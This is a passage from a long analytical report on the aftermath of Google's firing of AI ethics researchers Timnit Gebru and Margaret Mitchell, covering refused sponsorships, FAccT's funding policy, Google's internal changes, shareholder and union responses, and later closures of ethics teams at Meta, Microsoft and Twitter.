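On 10 May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) followed with a joint statement ending their sponsorship relationship with Google. Black in AI was Gebru's group, and Widening NLP supports under-represented groups in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The three organisations condemned the firing of Gebru, Mitchell and April Curley, a recruiter, and said they could not reconcile Google's conduct with their missions. They asked the company to permit research critical of its products, to start with the changes that Google Walkout had demanded, and to meet their leaders. According to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021), none of the three had rejected a corporate sponsor before. The article cites Wired for the amounts Google had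 given over the previous year, which were $20,000 to Queer in AI and $15,000 to Widening NLP.

Curley said Google fired her because it was tired of hearing her call out its racism, a reason unrelated to the risks of AI. The three groups exist to make the field safer for people it has excluded, so they might have broken with Google over her dismissal and Gebru's even if nobody had written a paper about language models.

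### What the refusals were worth

| Date | Who refused | What they refused | Known sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Individual reviewers | Unpaid reviewing | none involved |
| 26 February 2021 | FAccT's executive committee | Sponsorship of the 2021 conference | undisclosed |
| March 2021 | Kress-Gazit and one other academic | Attendance at a robotics event | none involved |
| March 2021 | Luke Stark | A research award | $60,000 |
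| March 2021 | Vijay Chidambaram | Future funding | none on offer |
| 10 May 2021 | Queer in AI | Sponsorship | $20,000 in the past year |
| 10 May 2021 | Widening NLP | Sponsorship | $15,000 in the past year |
| 10 May 2021 | Black in AI | Sponsorship | not reported |

The known sums add up to $95,000. Alphabet's revenue in 2020 was $182.5 billion, or nearly $5,800 a second, so $95,000 was about 16 seconds of revenue. FAccT's most expensive sponsorship package in 2022 cost $75,000. If Google had paid that much in 2021, and had also been giving Black in AI as much as $100,000 a year, the total would still have been under 50 seconds of revenue.

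Comparing the sums with Google's revenue shows how small they were, but it wrongly treats them as losses. Google kept the $60,000 that Stark refused, so any loss was in what the money would have bought.

Under FAccT's sponsorship policy for 2022, the *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, a sponsor that gave $75,000 received public thanks at the opening and closing sessions, a logo at one lunch and a large one on the website, up to eight free registrations, and the contact details of attendees who had agreed to share them. Google could easily do without most of this, since its researchers could pay to register and it had other ways of finding students to hire.

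The approval that sponsorship implies is harder to price. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), a report that the conference commissioned, lists six risks that sponsors pose to a conference. Some of these also look like reasons for a company to pay for sponsorship, such as gaining undeserved legitimacy, getting a head start in recruitment, and steering research towards questions that suit it.

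Google had gained some of this legitimacy through the Ethical AI team itself. At the 2020 FAccT conference in Barcelona, the team rented a flower shop outside the venue and hosted a fair for activist publications, with groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against police surveillance in Los Angeles. Young and colleagues, who criticize corporate sponsorship, call the fair FAccT's most successful attempt so far to include activists, and say it gave Google a "radical valence" among those attending. Google could not have gained that reputation through sponsorship alone, because it depended on employees whom the industry's critics trusted. Google had therefore probably lost much of it by firing Gebru and Mitchell, before any conference or professor refused its money.

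Google's managers knew that outsiders were losing trust in the company. At a staff meeting, an employee asked Jeff Dean about academics who said they would now read Google's papers with more scepticism. Dean replied that the way to "regain trust" was to keep publishing cutting-edge work, including on responsible AI. CNN Business, which obtained a recording, judged that the money mattered little to Google but that the dispute put its reputation among AI researchers at risk while it was competing for talent. Nobody seems to have measured whether scientists read or cited Google's work differently afterwards.

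### How long it lasted

For the 2022 conference, FAccT gave its steering committee, a larger body than the executive committee, a say over sponsors. Members had at least a week to object and had to give evidence about the particular organisation. Two objections to a returning sponsor triggered a vote. The rules favoured the sponsor, since the committee rejected it only if more than half the members voted and a majority of those who took a side were against. The sponsorship chairs then sent the sponsor a summary of the discussion.

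The steering committee voted to reject Google and Meta. This was a stronger decision than the suspension, which the executive committee had imposed under pressure within days of Mitchell's firing. The steering committee was applying settled rules, and it turned Google down for the second year running even though at least nine of its members worked for technology companies, including Google. But it rejected Meta as well, so members were evidently considering more than the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell, and the firings may have been only part of the case against Google.

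FAccT rejected Google as a sponsor but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned. That was a fifth of the conference's $365,000 in sponsorship. Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate gave the same amount, and no sponsor gave more. If the aim was to make Alphabet's leadership regret what Google did, accepting DeepMind's money undid most of the effect of rejecting Google, though there was an argument for treating the two companies separately because DeepMind's managers had not fired anyone on the Ethical AI team.

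Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that votes like this might punish only companies that had recently been in the news, even when other sponsors had much in common with them. The penalty would then discipline companies less effectively, because one that removed its critics quietly would escape it.

They decided against writing detailed criteria because no conference they knew of had managed to, and they expected endless arguments over interpretation. They recommended instead that FAccT declare that accepting money from a company such as Google or Meta did not mean endorsing its behaviour, and that it reject only sponsors who acted against the conference's own goals. (Barocas works at Microsoft Research, and the review states that he has a conflict of interest.) FAccT's current *Sponsorship Policy* includes such a disclaimer. It also keeps the vote, so members can still reject a company, but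 they no longer have to do so just to avoid seeming to approve of it. Rejection is therefore more damaging, and presumably less frequent.

It is unclear whether Google has sponsored FAccT under its own name since 2022. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Gebru's former laboratory, which would have made it awkward for the conference to keep accepting sponsorship from one and rejecting it from the other. The conference did continue to take money from companies. Microsoft announced that it was returning as a sponsor in 2024, the year after it closed one of its AI ethics teams. It is also unclear how long Stark and the three groups kept to their refusals, none of which had an end date.

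Other conferences accepted Google's sponsorship. *Google at CHI 2023* (Jules, 2023) describes the company as a "Hero Sponsor" of CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. In 2024 Google was a Diamond Sponsor of NeurIPS and sponsored the workshops of Women in Machine Learning and LatinX in AI, two groups with aims close to those of the three that had broken with the company. ACL's *Sponsors* page lists Google in the Diamond tier for the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The association had copied its policy on sponsors' conflicts of interest directly from FAccT's, but it still accepted Google as a sponsor.

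### Who pays for a refusal

Refusing money is easiest for people who can manage without it. Stark, whose department had enough funding without the award, noted that many researchers couldn't afford to turn one down. A small volunteer organisation that gives up $20,000 may have to cancel some of its activities, and the students who lose out are often the ones it is protesting to help.

FAccT's accounts for 2022 show the problem on a larger scale. The conference spent $786,500 and received $365,000 in sponsorship, of which $260,000 came from companies and $105,000 from foundations. It spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, and $80,000 on a programme for scholars from under-represented groups and a talk for the wider community. Together these cost $270,000, about as much as companies gave, so refusing all company money without cutting anything else would have left almost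 nothing for the people who most needed help to attend.

Registration fees could not have filled the gap either. They raised $187,000, while the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and the ACM's fee came to $336,500. (Barocas and Hildebrandt give $386,500 for these essentials, apparently because they included $50,000 for invited speakers.) Another $223,000 came from an ACM grant that was about to run out. Turning down only Google cost much less, at most $75,000 at the 2022 prices, and less if another sponsor took its place.

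Barocas and Hildebrandt also defend taking money from the companies under study. They argue that sponsorship works as a kind of tax on the businesses that contribute most to the problems the conference discusses. Proper taxation, with independent public bodies distributing the proceeds, would be better, but it isn't available in many countries. Foundation money is not obviously cleaner, since many foundations are funded by technology fortunes and invest in the same companies. An academic conference that wins a foundation grant may also be taking money from civil society organisations that have no other source.

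The same review contains several replies. A sponsor's money pays for some people to attend, but the sponsor's presence may keep away others who feel unwelcome or don't want to seem to endorse it. A conference that can't survive without a sponsor will also struggle to refuse that sponsor's demands. Barocas and Hildebrandt therefore wanted FAccT to cover its essential costs from registration fees, to take no more than 20% of its sponsorship from any one source, and eventually to get less from industry than from everyone else. In 2022 the four largest sponsors each provided 20.5% of the sponsorship, just over that limit. The current policy has no such cap.

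Another objection is that refusals leave the money to people who criticize Google less, and that if every critic refused as Stark did, the company would fund only its supporters. Stark had planned to examine a controversial commercial use of AI. Whoever got the $60,000 in his place, if anyone did, may have chosen a subject less awkward for Google.

Young and colleagues give reasons to think that a company can still influence research when its critics accept its funding. They note that tobacco companies paid for research into subjects such as the link between heredity and cancer. This research didn't threaten the industry, and the industry's lawyers cited it as independent evidence that the causes of lung disease were uncertain. A funder can influence a field this way by choosing whom to fund, without corrupting any researcher. In medicine, company-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor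 even when their methods are sound, because companies can choose which results to publish and how to interpret them.

The comparison with drug trials, in which a company pays for a study of its own product, fits some kinds of funding better than others. FAccT's sponsors pay into a general fund and have no say over papers or speakers, and Google's award to Stark came without conditions. Young and colleagues' main example, an audit of a hiring tool made by the company Pymetrics, is closer to a drug trial. FAccT published the audit in 2021. Pymetrics had funded the university team and set the scope of the audit, and four of the eight authors worked there, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed all this, but the company still advertised the product as "independently audited". Pymetrics was not on FAccT's list of sponsors that year, so a stricter sponsorship policy would not have covered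 the audit. Young and colleagues want a funding register for all of computer science instead.

Anyone who wants conferences to refuse company money has to say who would replace it. Klaudia Jaźwińska, whose work Barocas and Hildebrandt drew on, looked at the main sponsors of the top 25 computer science conferences and found no nonprofit organisation or government science agency among the ten largest. The US National Science Foundation sponsored five of them, typically giving $15,000 to $25,000 each time, so replacing one $75,000 sponsor would take at least three such grants.

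## What Google changed after the firings, and what it did not

Google lost very little when academics refused its money, but its managers still tried to repair the damage. Between December 2020 and May 2021, Google apologised to its staff twice, reviewed Gebru's departure, changed some rules, put its ethics researchers under a new executive and promised to double their number.

### Two apologies and a private review

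On 9 December 2020, a week after Gebru left, Pichai wrote to all staff that her departure had "seeded doubts" and led some people to question their place at Google. "I want to say how sorry I am for that," he added, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). Gebru replied on Twitter that he was sorry "for how it played out" and not for what Google had done to her. Pichai also avoided calling the departure a firing or a resignation, according to CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar*.

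On 19 February 2021 Google finished the review that Pichai had promised, and kept the findings to itself. Jeff Dean apologised to staff for the company's lack of sensitivity and announced four changes, which appear in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) and in KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*, a CNN Business story:

- Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures.
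- Google would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees.
- Work on diversity and inclusion would count towards the evaluation and pay of vice-presidents and above.
- Google would streamline its process for publishing research and clarify the rules for sensitive papers.

Gebru said she had presumably lost her job for requesting some of the things Google now said it should do. Only the change to publishing directly affects what an ethics researcher can say about Google's products. Dean announced the new check on departures on the same day Google fired Mitchell. Under it, a human resources officer might stop a manager from firing someone in anger, or might just make sure that the firing would stand up in court.

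The day before, Google had put ten teams working on ethics, fairness and accessibility under Marian Croak. She already knew the dispute, having moderated a December meeting between Dean and Kacholia on one side and researchers and Black employees on the other. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) quotes her saying, in a video about her new job, that she wanted people in the field to talk "in a more diplomatic way". VentureBeat noted that the announcement mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell. Grant and Bass also learned from a person familiar with the change that Kacholia would no longer oversee the Ethical AI team, which was the clearest concession the team won.

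| What the team demanded in December 2020 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Take Kacholia out of its chain of management | Did so in February 2021 |
| Offer Gebru her job back at a higher level | Did not reinstate her |
| Have Kacholia and Dean apologise to her | Dean apologised to staff for how Google had handled her exit |
| Explain the dismissal and open up the review of papers | Kept its findings private and promised clearer rules for papers |
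| Commit itself publicly to academic integrity | Dean told a staff meeting that Google wanted research on ethical AI |
| Investigate how it handled complaints about working conditions | Said it was hiring consultants to assess racial equity in the AI organisation |
| Train managers in racial literacy | Tied senior managers' pay partly to diversity goals |

### The review of sensitive papers

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a stage to its vetting of research, requiring researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of dozens of subjects (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, Insurance Journal, 2020). The subjects included bias in Google's own services, face analysis, China, the oil industry and self-driving vehicles. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020, six months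 before Gebru left, so Google can't have introduced it in response to her case. Reuters could not establish whether her paper had gone through this review.

Reuters found three papers that Google had asked researchers to soften. A senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems, the software that picks what YouTube shows next, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had warned of disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In a paper on translation, the researchers toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, and the researchers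 removed a discussion of the legal risks.

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the third paper, was the researcher who complained of "deeply insidious" edits. In an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021, he wrote that the lawyers had required changing "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had deleted references to Google's technology. Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the tone, and said they had edited the paper thoroughly because they found legal terms used inaccurately. That could explain why they removed "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it does not explain well why they replaced "dangers".

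Dean admitted at a staff meeting on 19 February that the review of sensitive topics "is and was confusing", and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Another executive said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, all researchers would have it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters report based on a recording. Google therefore planned to narrow the review and make it more predictable, but not to abolish it.

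Sixteen months later, Google declined to say whether it had changed its process for approving research papers. Alex Hanna, who left the Ethical AI team in February 2022, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that approval was still "arbitrary" and depended heavily on which reviewer a paper got. Hanna had joined a research institute that Gebru founded, so she wasn't neutral, but she had been through the process herself.

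### The promise to double the staff

On 11 May 2021, Croak announced at a Wall Street Journal festival that Google would double her team to 200 researchers over the coming years. Pichai had also agreed to increase the budget of a team that checks code and products for harm. *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Kanebridge News, reports both commitments. Black in AI and two other groups had cut ties with Google the day before the announcement. Croak gave a commercial reason for the expansion: "It severely damages the brand if things aren't done in an ethical way."

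If Google had kept this promise, it would probably have been the most expensive consequence of the firings. Another 100 researchers at $300,000 to $500,000 each, the pay range Belfield quoted for AI specialists, would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. That is over 300 times the $95,000 in known grants and sponsorship that academics refused, but less than two hours of Alphabet's revenue. Google might have hired many of these people anyway as it put AI into more products.

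Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) noted that Croak gave no timetable or budget figures. Meredith Whittaker, an organiser of the 2018 walkout, said Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated".

The best evidence on whether the team doubled comes from Google's own blog. In March 2022, *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) reported that Croak's team and a second one, Responsible Innovation, together had "more than 200 people". Croak had promised 200 in her team alone. She had probably not reached that number by then, because the second team would have had to be tiny or the total well above 200. In June 2022 Google refused to give Tech Brew any figures. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said her teams were still growing.

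Google later reorganised the teams, which made the promise impossible to check. Early in 2024 Responsible Innovation, which reviewed projects against Google's AI principles, lost its founder, Jen Gennai. Google moved 90% of the team's members to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details (OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, summarising Wired's report). That April, Google moved its research division's responsible AI teams to DeepMind, and in 2026 it moved its responsibility team again.

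A larger team would not necessarily have had more influence. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division whom Google had just put on paid leave, told Tech Brew that other parts of the company did not have to ask the division for ethics reviews. He said his colleagues had to persuade them that ethics would improve the product, and if they failed, the product went ahead. He still thought Google was "heading in the right direction", and said YouTube and the team behind Safe Search did ask for reviews. Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, said merging the teams had made it easier for them to work together and given them more visibility within Google.

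### What Congress obtained

The nine members of Congress who wrote to Pichai in December 2020, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, asked about Gebru's exit and the review of papers. They also asked for concrete plans on bias in large language models, corporate influence over AI research, and Google's lack of diversity, according to alphabetworkers in *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*. Any reply from Google got little publicity. Two months later, Google closed its inquiry and withheld the findings even from its own staff.

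In June 2021 Wyden and four other senators asked Google for an audit of racial equity at the company and on its platforms, and mentioned Gebru's case, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit*. They noted that Facebook and Airbnb had carried out such audits under outside pressure. Ten House members, again including Clarke, made the same request later that month. The letters could not compel Google to act, and a year later shareholders were still calling for an audit.

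### The shareholder votes

The best measure of investors' reaction is a pair of votes on whistleblower protection. In 2020, before Google fired Gebru, a proposal for Alphabet's board to report on whether it could strengthen its whistleblower policies won 4.92% of the vote, according to *Alphabet, Inc* (2020) by the investment firm Trillium. The next year's proposal, which cited Gebru's firing, was for an independent review of how well the policies protected human rights. Support more than doubled, to 10.38%, according to Trillium's *Alphabet* (2021).

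Support among outside shareholders was higher than both percentages, because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each. They controlled 52.7% of the votes in 2026. If their share was similar in 2020 and 2021 and they opposed both proposals, support among everyone else rose from about 10% to 22%.

It isn't clear how much of that increase was due to Gebru. The second proposal also cited the labour board's complaint from December 2020, and an international network of investors had asked its members that month to consider whistleblower protection. Alphabet urged shareholders to vote no because its policies already prohibited retaliation, and said it had updated them since September 2020, according to a news report on Global Sustain, so the updates may have begun before Gebru left.

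A majority of Alphabet's outside shareholders could not force the company to act. In 2022 about 64.3% of independent shareholders supported a racial equity audit, but the founders' votes defeated it (Open MIC's *Majority of Alphabet Independent Shareholders Vote To Support A Racial Equity Audit*). Outside shareholders could still sell their shares, but their votes could do little more than embarrass the board.

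### The Alphabet Workers Union

The Alphabet Workers Union went public on 4 January 2021, a month after Gebru left, and its leaders cited her dismissal, according to DW's *Google employees form labor union*. Gebru had herself called for a union at a research workshop in December, to protect researchers from retaliation. But in its own history, the union traces its origins to the 2018 walkout and Google's firing of four activists in 2019, and doesn't mention Gebru. Its founders began planning with an established union, the Communications Workers of America, in January 2020. Her case gave the new union a well-known example of what it was for, and probably some members, but the union would almost certainly have existed without her.

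The union started with at least 225 members, who each agreed to contribute 1% of their pay, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). That was under 0.2% of Alphabet's employees, and less than a tenth of the number who signed the letter for Gebru. Google responded that it would "continue engaging directly with all our employees", which meant it had no plans to bargain with the union (WHYY's *Google workers launch union to press grievances with executives*).

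The union's gains since then have mostly concerned contractors. In December 2024, workers on the Google Help team won the union's first contract at a Google office, according to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. In April 2026, the labour board ruled that Google had illegally refused to bargain over writers and design analysts employed through Accenture. Google argues that it isn't their direct employer, and the ruling allows it to take that question to court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). None of this protects a staff researcher whose paper upsets a vice-president.

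US labour law doesn't make firing an activist expensive. The National Labor Relations Board can order a company to reinstate someone with back pay but can't impose punitive damages, and appeals can last for years (Fortune, 2021). In September 2021, Google settled with Laurence Berland, one of the activists it had fired in 2019. It reached another settlement, on undisclosed terms, in March 2022. Kathryn Spiers, an engineer covered by the second settlement, said that Google could fire anyone it liked if it was willing to fight in court, and that there was "no real recourse" (Masmoudi, 2022).

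### The 2024 protest firings

On 16 April 2024 Google employees protested against Project Nimbus at offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Under the $1.2 billion contract, Google and Amazon provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Sit-ins in New York and California lasted nearly ten hours. Alba and Love (2024) reported that Google had fired 28 employees over the protests. According to National Review, police arrested at least nine people, and Google fired about 20 more employees the following week. The organisers, No Tech for Apartheid, said Google had fired about 50 in total, which Google would not confirm.

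Google told one of the fired workers that she had broken its code of conduct and its policy on harassment, discrimination and retaliation. No Tech for Apartheid said that several of those fired had not taken part in the protests, while Google said that it had investigated everyone individually (NPR's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024)). If so, it completed 28 investigations in about a day, whereas Mitchell's took a month. The same week, Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, told staff that "this is a business" and not a place to disrupt colleagues or debate politics. (This was also the note in which he moved the responsible AI teams to DeepMind.)

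The fired workers argued in a complaint to the labour board that they had been discussing their working conditions, which included building software for governments, according to The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024). Another charge, filed that August, accused Google of coercive workplace rules. The board's docket, NLRB's *Google* (2024), shows a settlement in March 2025.

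These cases differ from Gebru's in several ways. The protesters occupied offices, which many employers would punish whatever the cause. They objected to one of Google's customers, and their complaint did not depend on research that Google had tried to suppress. Google also had not relied on them to vouch for its products, so their departure gave academics less reason to doubt its research.

Project Maven is a better comparison because that protest was also about a government contract. Google gave up Maven, but it kept Nimbus and fired employees who protested. The Maven protesters mostly signed a letter, though, and Google might have tolerated a letter about Nimbus too.

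### Goodwill or avoidance

Google does poorly on the three tests for discipline. It reinstated neither Gebru nor Mitchell. It announced new rules, but nobody outside the company can tell how much difference they made. It also fired Mitchell, the next comparable critic after Gebru. The 2024 firings are weaker evidence because the protesters' conduct was so different, but they don't suggest that Google had become more patient with critics.

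One reading of the 2021 changes is that Google revised its procedures and promised more staff to regain goodwill. Dean and Croak both talked about restoring trust, and Croak linked ethics to Google's brand. Google made its promises while reporters and academics were watching, and a year later it would not say whether it had kept them. Companies often keep team sizes private, so this silence proves little by itself, but Google would have had good reason to announce that it had doubled the team.

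The other reading is that Google learned to prevent such disputes, though it had begun trying to before it fired anyone on the Ethical AI team. A questionnaire can flag an awkward paper before anyone writes it, and a human resources review can catch an email like Kacholia's before it is sent. Google also broke up Responsible Innovation by moving most of its staff, which gave few of them a reason to complain in public. But the review of sensitive topics dates from June 2020, and the union says Google locked down internal discussion forums in early 2019. If Google was learning, it probably learned at least as much from Maven and the walkout as from the firings.

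The goodwill reading fits 2021 better, mainly because the promises were so public and so hard to verify. Neither reading explains 2024 well, because Google fired dozens of people in front of reporters, which was unlikely to avoid a dispute and even less likely to win goodwill. Its executives may have thought that a $1.2 billion contract and order in the offices were worth a few weeks of bad press. They also had the precedent of the Gebru affair, which had cost Google no measurable revenue.

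## 2022 and 2023: teams cut at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft closed four whole teams that worked on the ethics of their products. Critics had objected when Google removed two people, but these closures seem to have prompted no petition comparable to the one for Gebru. Advertisers and regulators did turn against Twitter, but over other complaints.

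### Two closures at Meta

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president at Facebook, set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018. It was unrelated to the Google team of the same name. Its roughly two dozen engineers and ethics specialists looked for ways new products might harm society, and consulted academics, users and outside privacy experts. A commentary in Fortune (2022) traces teams of this kind to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that allegedly misused the data of millions of Facebook users. If so, Facebook probably wanted the team for credibility as well as advice.

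The company, by then called Meta, disbanded the team in 2022, a year after Stewart published a blog post explaining her optimism about its work. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that most members would move to other roles, though Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. According to *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team”* (Tech Newsday, 2022), a spokesperson said that Meta remained committed to the team's goals but could better spend the money on teams that dealt with specific issues. Meta was also cutting costs. In July it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January.

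Meta also had a separate Responsible AI team. In June 2022 the company handed control of much of its AI work back to its product groups, because a central organisation had found it hard to build AI deeply into the products. As part of that change, it put Responsible AI under its Social Impact team (Meta, 2022). The following March, Responsible AI's director, Esteban Arcaute, said that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Meta laid off some of the team that year, and in November it split the rest between generative AI products and AI infrastructure.

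TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* relies on outsiders' guesses because Meta did not answer the trade publication's questions. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that the team had contributed too little to revenue, or that Meta expected compliance with new AI laws to matter more than advice from its own ethicists. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, saw some sense in having ethicists work beside engineers, but thought a company still needed a separate group to oversee risk and compliance. Meta had also decentralised much of its other AI work, which makes it more plausible that it simply preferred a decentralised structure.

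### Microsoft closes a team in two stages

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. They turned the company's general AI principles into advice designers could use, and created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help them imagine how a product might do harm. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes how the team ended.

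In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that the pressure from Microsoft's two top executives to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He said the team was "evolving" and would not go away. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

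Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its AI principles, in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. It told Bove that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics. A former member of the closed team objected that product staff used to read the office's principles without knowing how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them how. Outsiders could not tell whether the people now in product teams were doing that job.

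In 2022 the team's researchers tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that anyone could closely imitate an artist's work by typing the artist's name and a medium. In a memo, they warned of harm to artists and to Microsoft's brand. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

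### Twitter lays off its team

Twitter set up its machine-learning ethics team in 2021, in the months after the firings at Google, and deliberately recruited researchers who had criticised large technology companies, according to Gizmodo (2022). Rumman Chowdhury, a well-known specialist in algorithmic ethics, led the team. It found evidence of racial bias in Twitter's photo-cropping software, which the company then stopped using. The team also reported that Twitter's algorithms promoted right-leaning news sources more than others, and ran a contest for outsiders to find further biases.

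Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The company's ethics team knew that Musk intended to eliminate it and had hurried to publish months of research before the takeover. On the evening of 3 November, Twitter began laying off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees, including all but one member of the ethics team. It gave no separate explanation for closing the team, but told all staff by email that the layoffs would put the company "on a healthy path".

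Academics were sorry to see the team go. In WIRED's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter’s ‘Ethical AI’ Team*, Ali Alkhatib of the University of San Francisco called the team one of the few corporate ethics teams worth taking seriously and said he taught its work in his classes. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech valued the access it gave outsiders, but said they could not easily tell whether it had any influence within Twitter.

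### Why the reaction was weaker

| Team | Size | How it ended | Company's explanation | Known fallout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI, December 2020 to February 2021 | about a dozen | Google fired both leaders and kept the team | One leader resigned and the other broke security rules | 2,695 staff signatures, resignations, $95,000 in refused funding, a letter from Congress |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | about two dozen | Meta moved most members | Teams on specific issues would use the money better | Critical press |
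| Twitter, machine-learning ethics, November 2022 | not reported | Twitter laid off all but one | None for this team | Academics' public regret |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, March 2023 | about 30 in 2020, seven at the end | Microsoft moved most members and laid off others | More people in product teams do this work | Critical press, a leaked recording |
| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | not reported | Meta laid off some members and moved the rest | No reply to TechTarget; earlier in 2023, closer ties to product groups | Critical press |

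Bove surveyed the cuts in March 2023 and mentioned no petition or regulator's letter about the teams at Meta or Microsoft. Small protests may have gone unreported, but a petition with thousands of signatures would have been hard to miss.

Mass layoffs made the cuts at Twitter and Microsoft less conspicuous. Twitter's ethics researchers left with thousands of colleagues, and Microsoft closed its team while cutting 10,000 jobs. Layoffs make it hard to argue that a company has singled someone out, and colleagues who fear for their own jobs are presumably slower to sign petitions. The 11,000 people Meta laid off in November 2022 included a whole 50-person team that did research on machine-learning infrastructure, according to VentureBeat. But Meta had closed Responsible Innovation two months before those layoffs and split up Responsible AI a year after them, and there was still little reaction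 to either closure.

None of the four cases centred on a suppressed paper. Microsoft came closest, with its memo and a recorded argument between staff and a vice-president, but employees described the dispute to Platformer anonymously. Twitter had a well-known researcher in Chowdhury, but no one has shown that she lost her job over a particular finding. At Google, by contrast, a prominent scientist could point to a paper that her managers had told her to withdraw, so anyone who wanted to protest knew whom to support and what to demand.

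Meta and Microsoft also moved most of the affected staff to other jobs within the company. Those employees had less reason to complain in public, and their colleagues couldn't demand that the company rehire people who had never left. This doesn't explain the reaction at Twitter, which fired nearly the whole team.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 came after the first two closures, so it can't explain why they drew so little protest, but it may have mattered at Microsoft. When the company relaunched its search engine with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion in revenue a year, or about $38 million a week. A team that delayed such a gain by one week would have cost Microsoft about 400 times the $95,000 that academics refused from Google. ChatGPT therefore greatly raised the benefit of removing people whose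 job included telling colleagues to slow down.

It also gave reporters and critics other things to worry about. Bove's article on the ethics cuts gives much of its space to an open letter, published the same day, that called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Musk, who had closed Twitter's ethics team less than five months earlier, signed the letter. Meta broke up Responsible AI the same week OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a much bigger story.

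The academic response to Google had also depended on Gebru and Mitchell's ties to FAccT, the conference that suspended Google's sponsorship. Microsoft closed a team that mainly advised its own designers, and it kept many researchers whom the conference's organisers knew well. Barocas and Hildebrandt count seven people with ties to Microsoft among the 72 members of FAccT's steering committee, more than from any other company. Members could still force a vote on a sponsor under the FAccT rules for 2023, so they had a way to penalise Microsoft. When the company returned as a sponsor in 2024, its researchers had seven papers accepted, including a Best Paper award winner, according to Microsoft (2024). FAccT had rejected Meta's sponsorship in 2022, but before Meta closed either team.

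Academics had less leverage over Twitter, because they needed its data more than its new owner needed their approval. Twitter had given the FAccT conference only $10,000 in 2022, and by March 2023 it was offering access to its data starting at $42,000 a month, more than most researchers could pay.

The only factor common to all four closures is that no well-known person had a specific public complaint. Four cases are too few to prove that this was decisive, especially as each company had at least one other advantage that Google lacked.

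### What Twitter's advertisers and regulators objected to

Twitter is a hard case because it lost far more than Google did, and the losses began within days of closing its ethics team. Its monthly US advertising revenue was at least 55% lower than a year earlier in every month after the takeover, and 78% lower in December 2022, according to figures given to Reuters and published in the Cyprus Mail (2023). In Britain, revenue fell by 66% in 2023 and another 58% in 2024, to $39.8 million, a total drop of about 86% in two years (Fortune, 2026).

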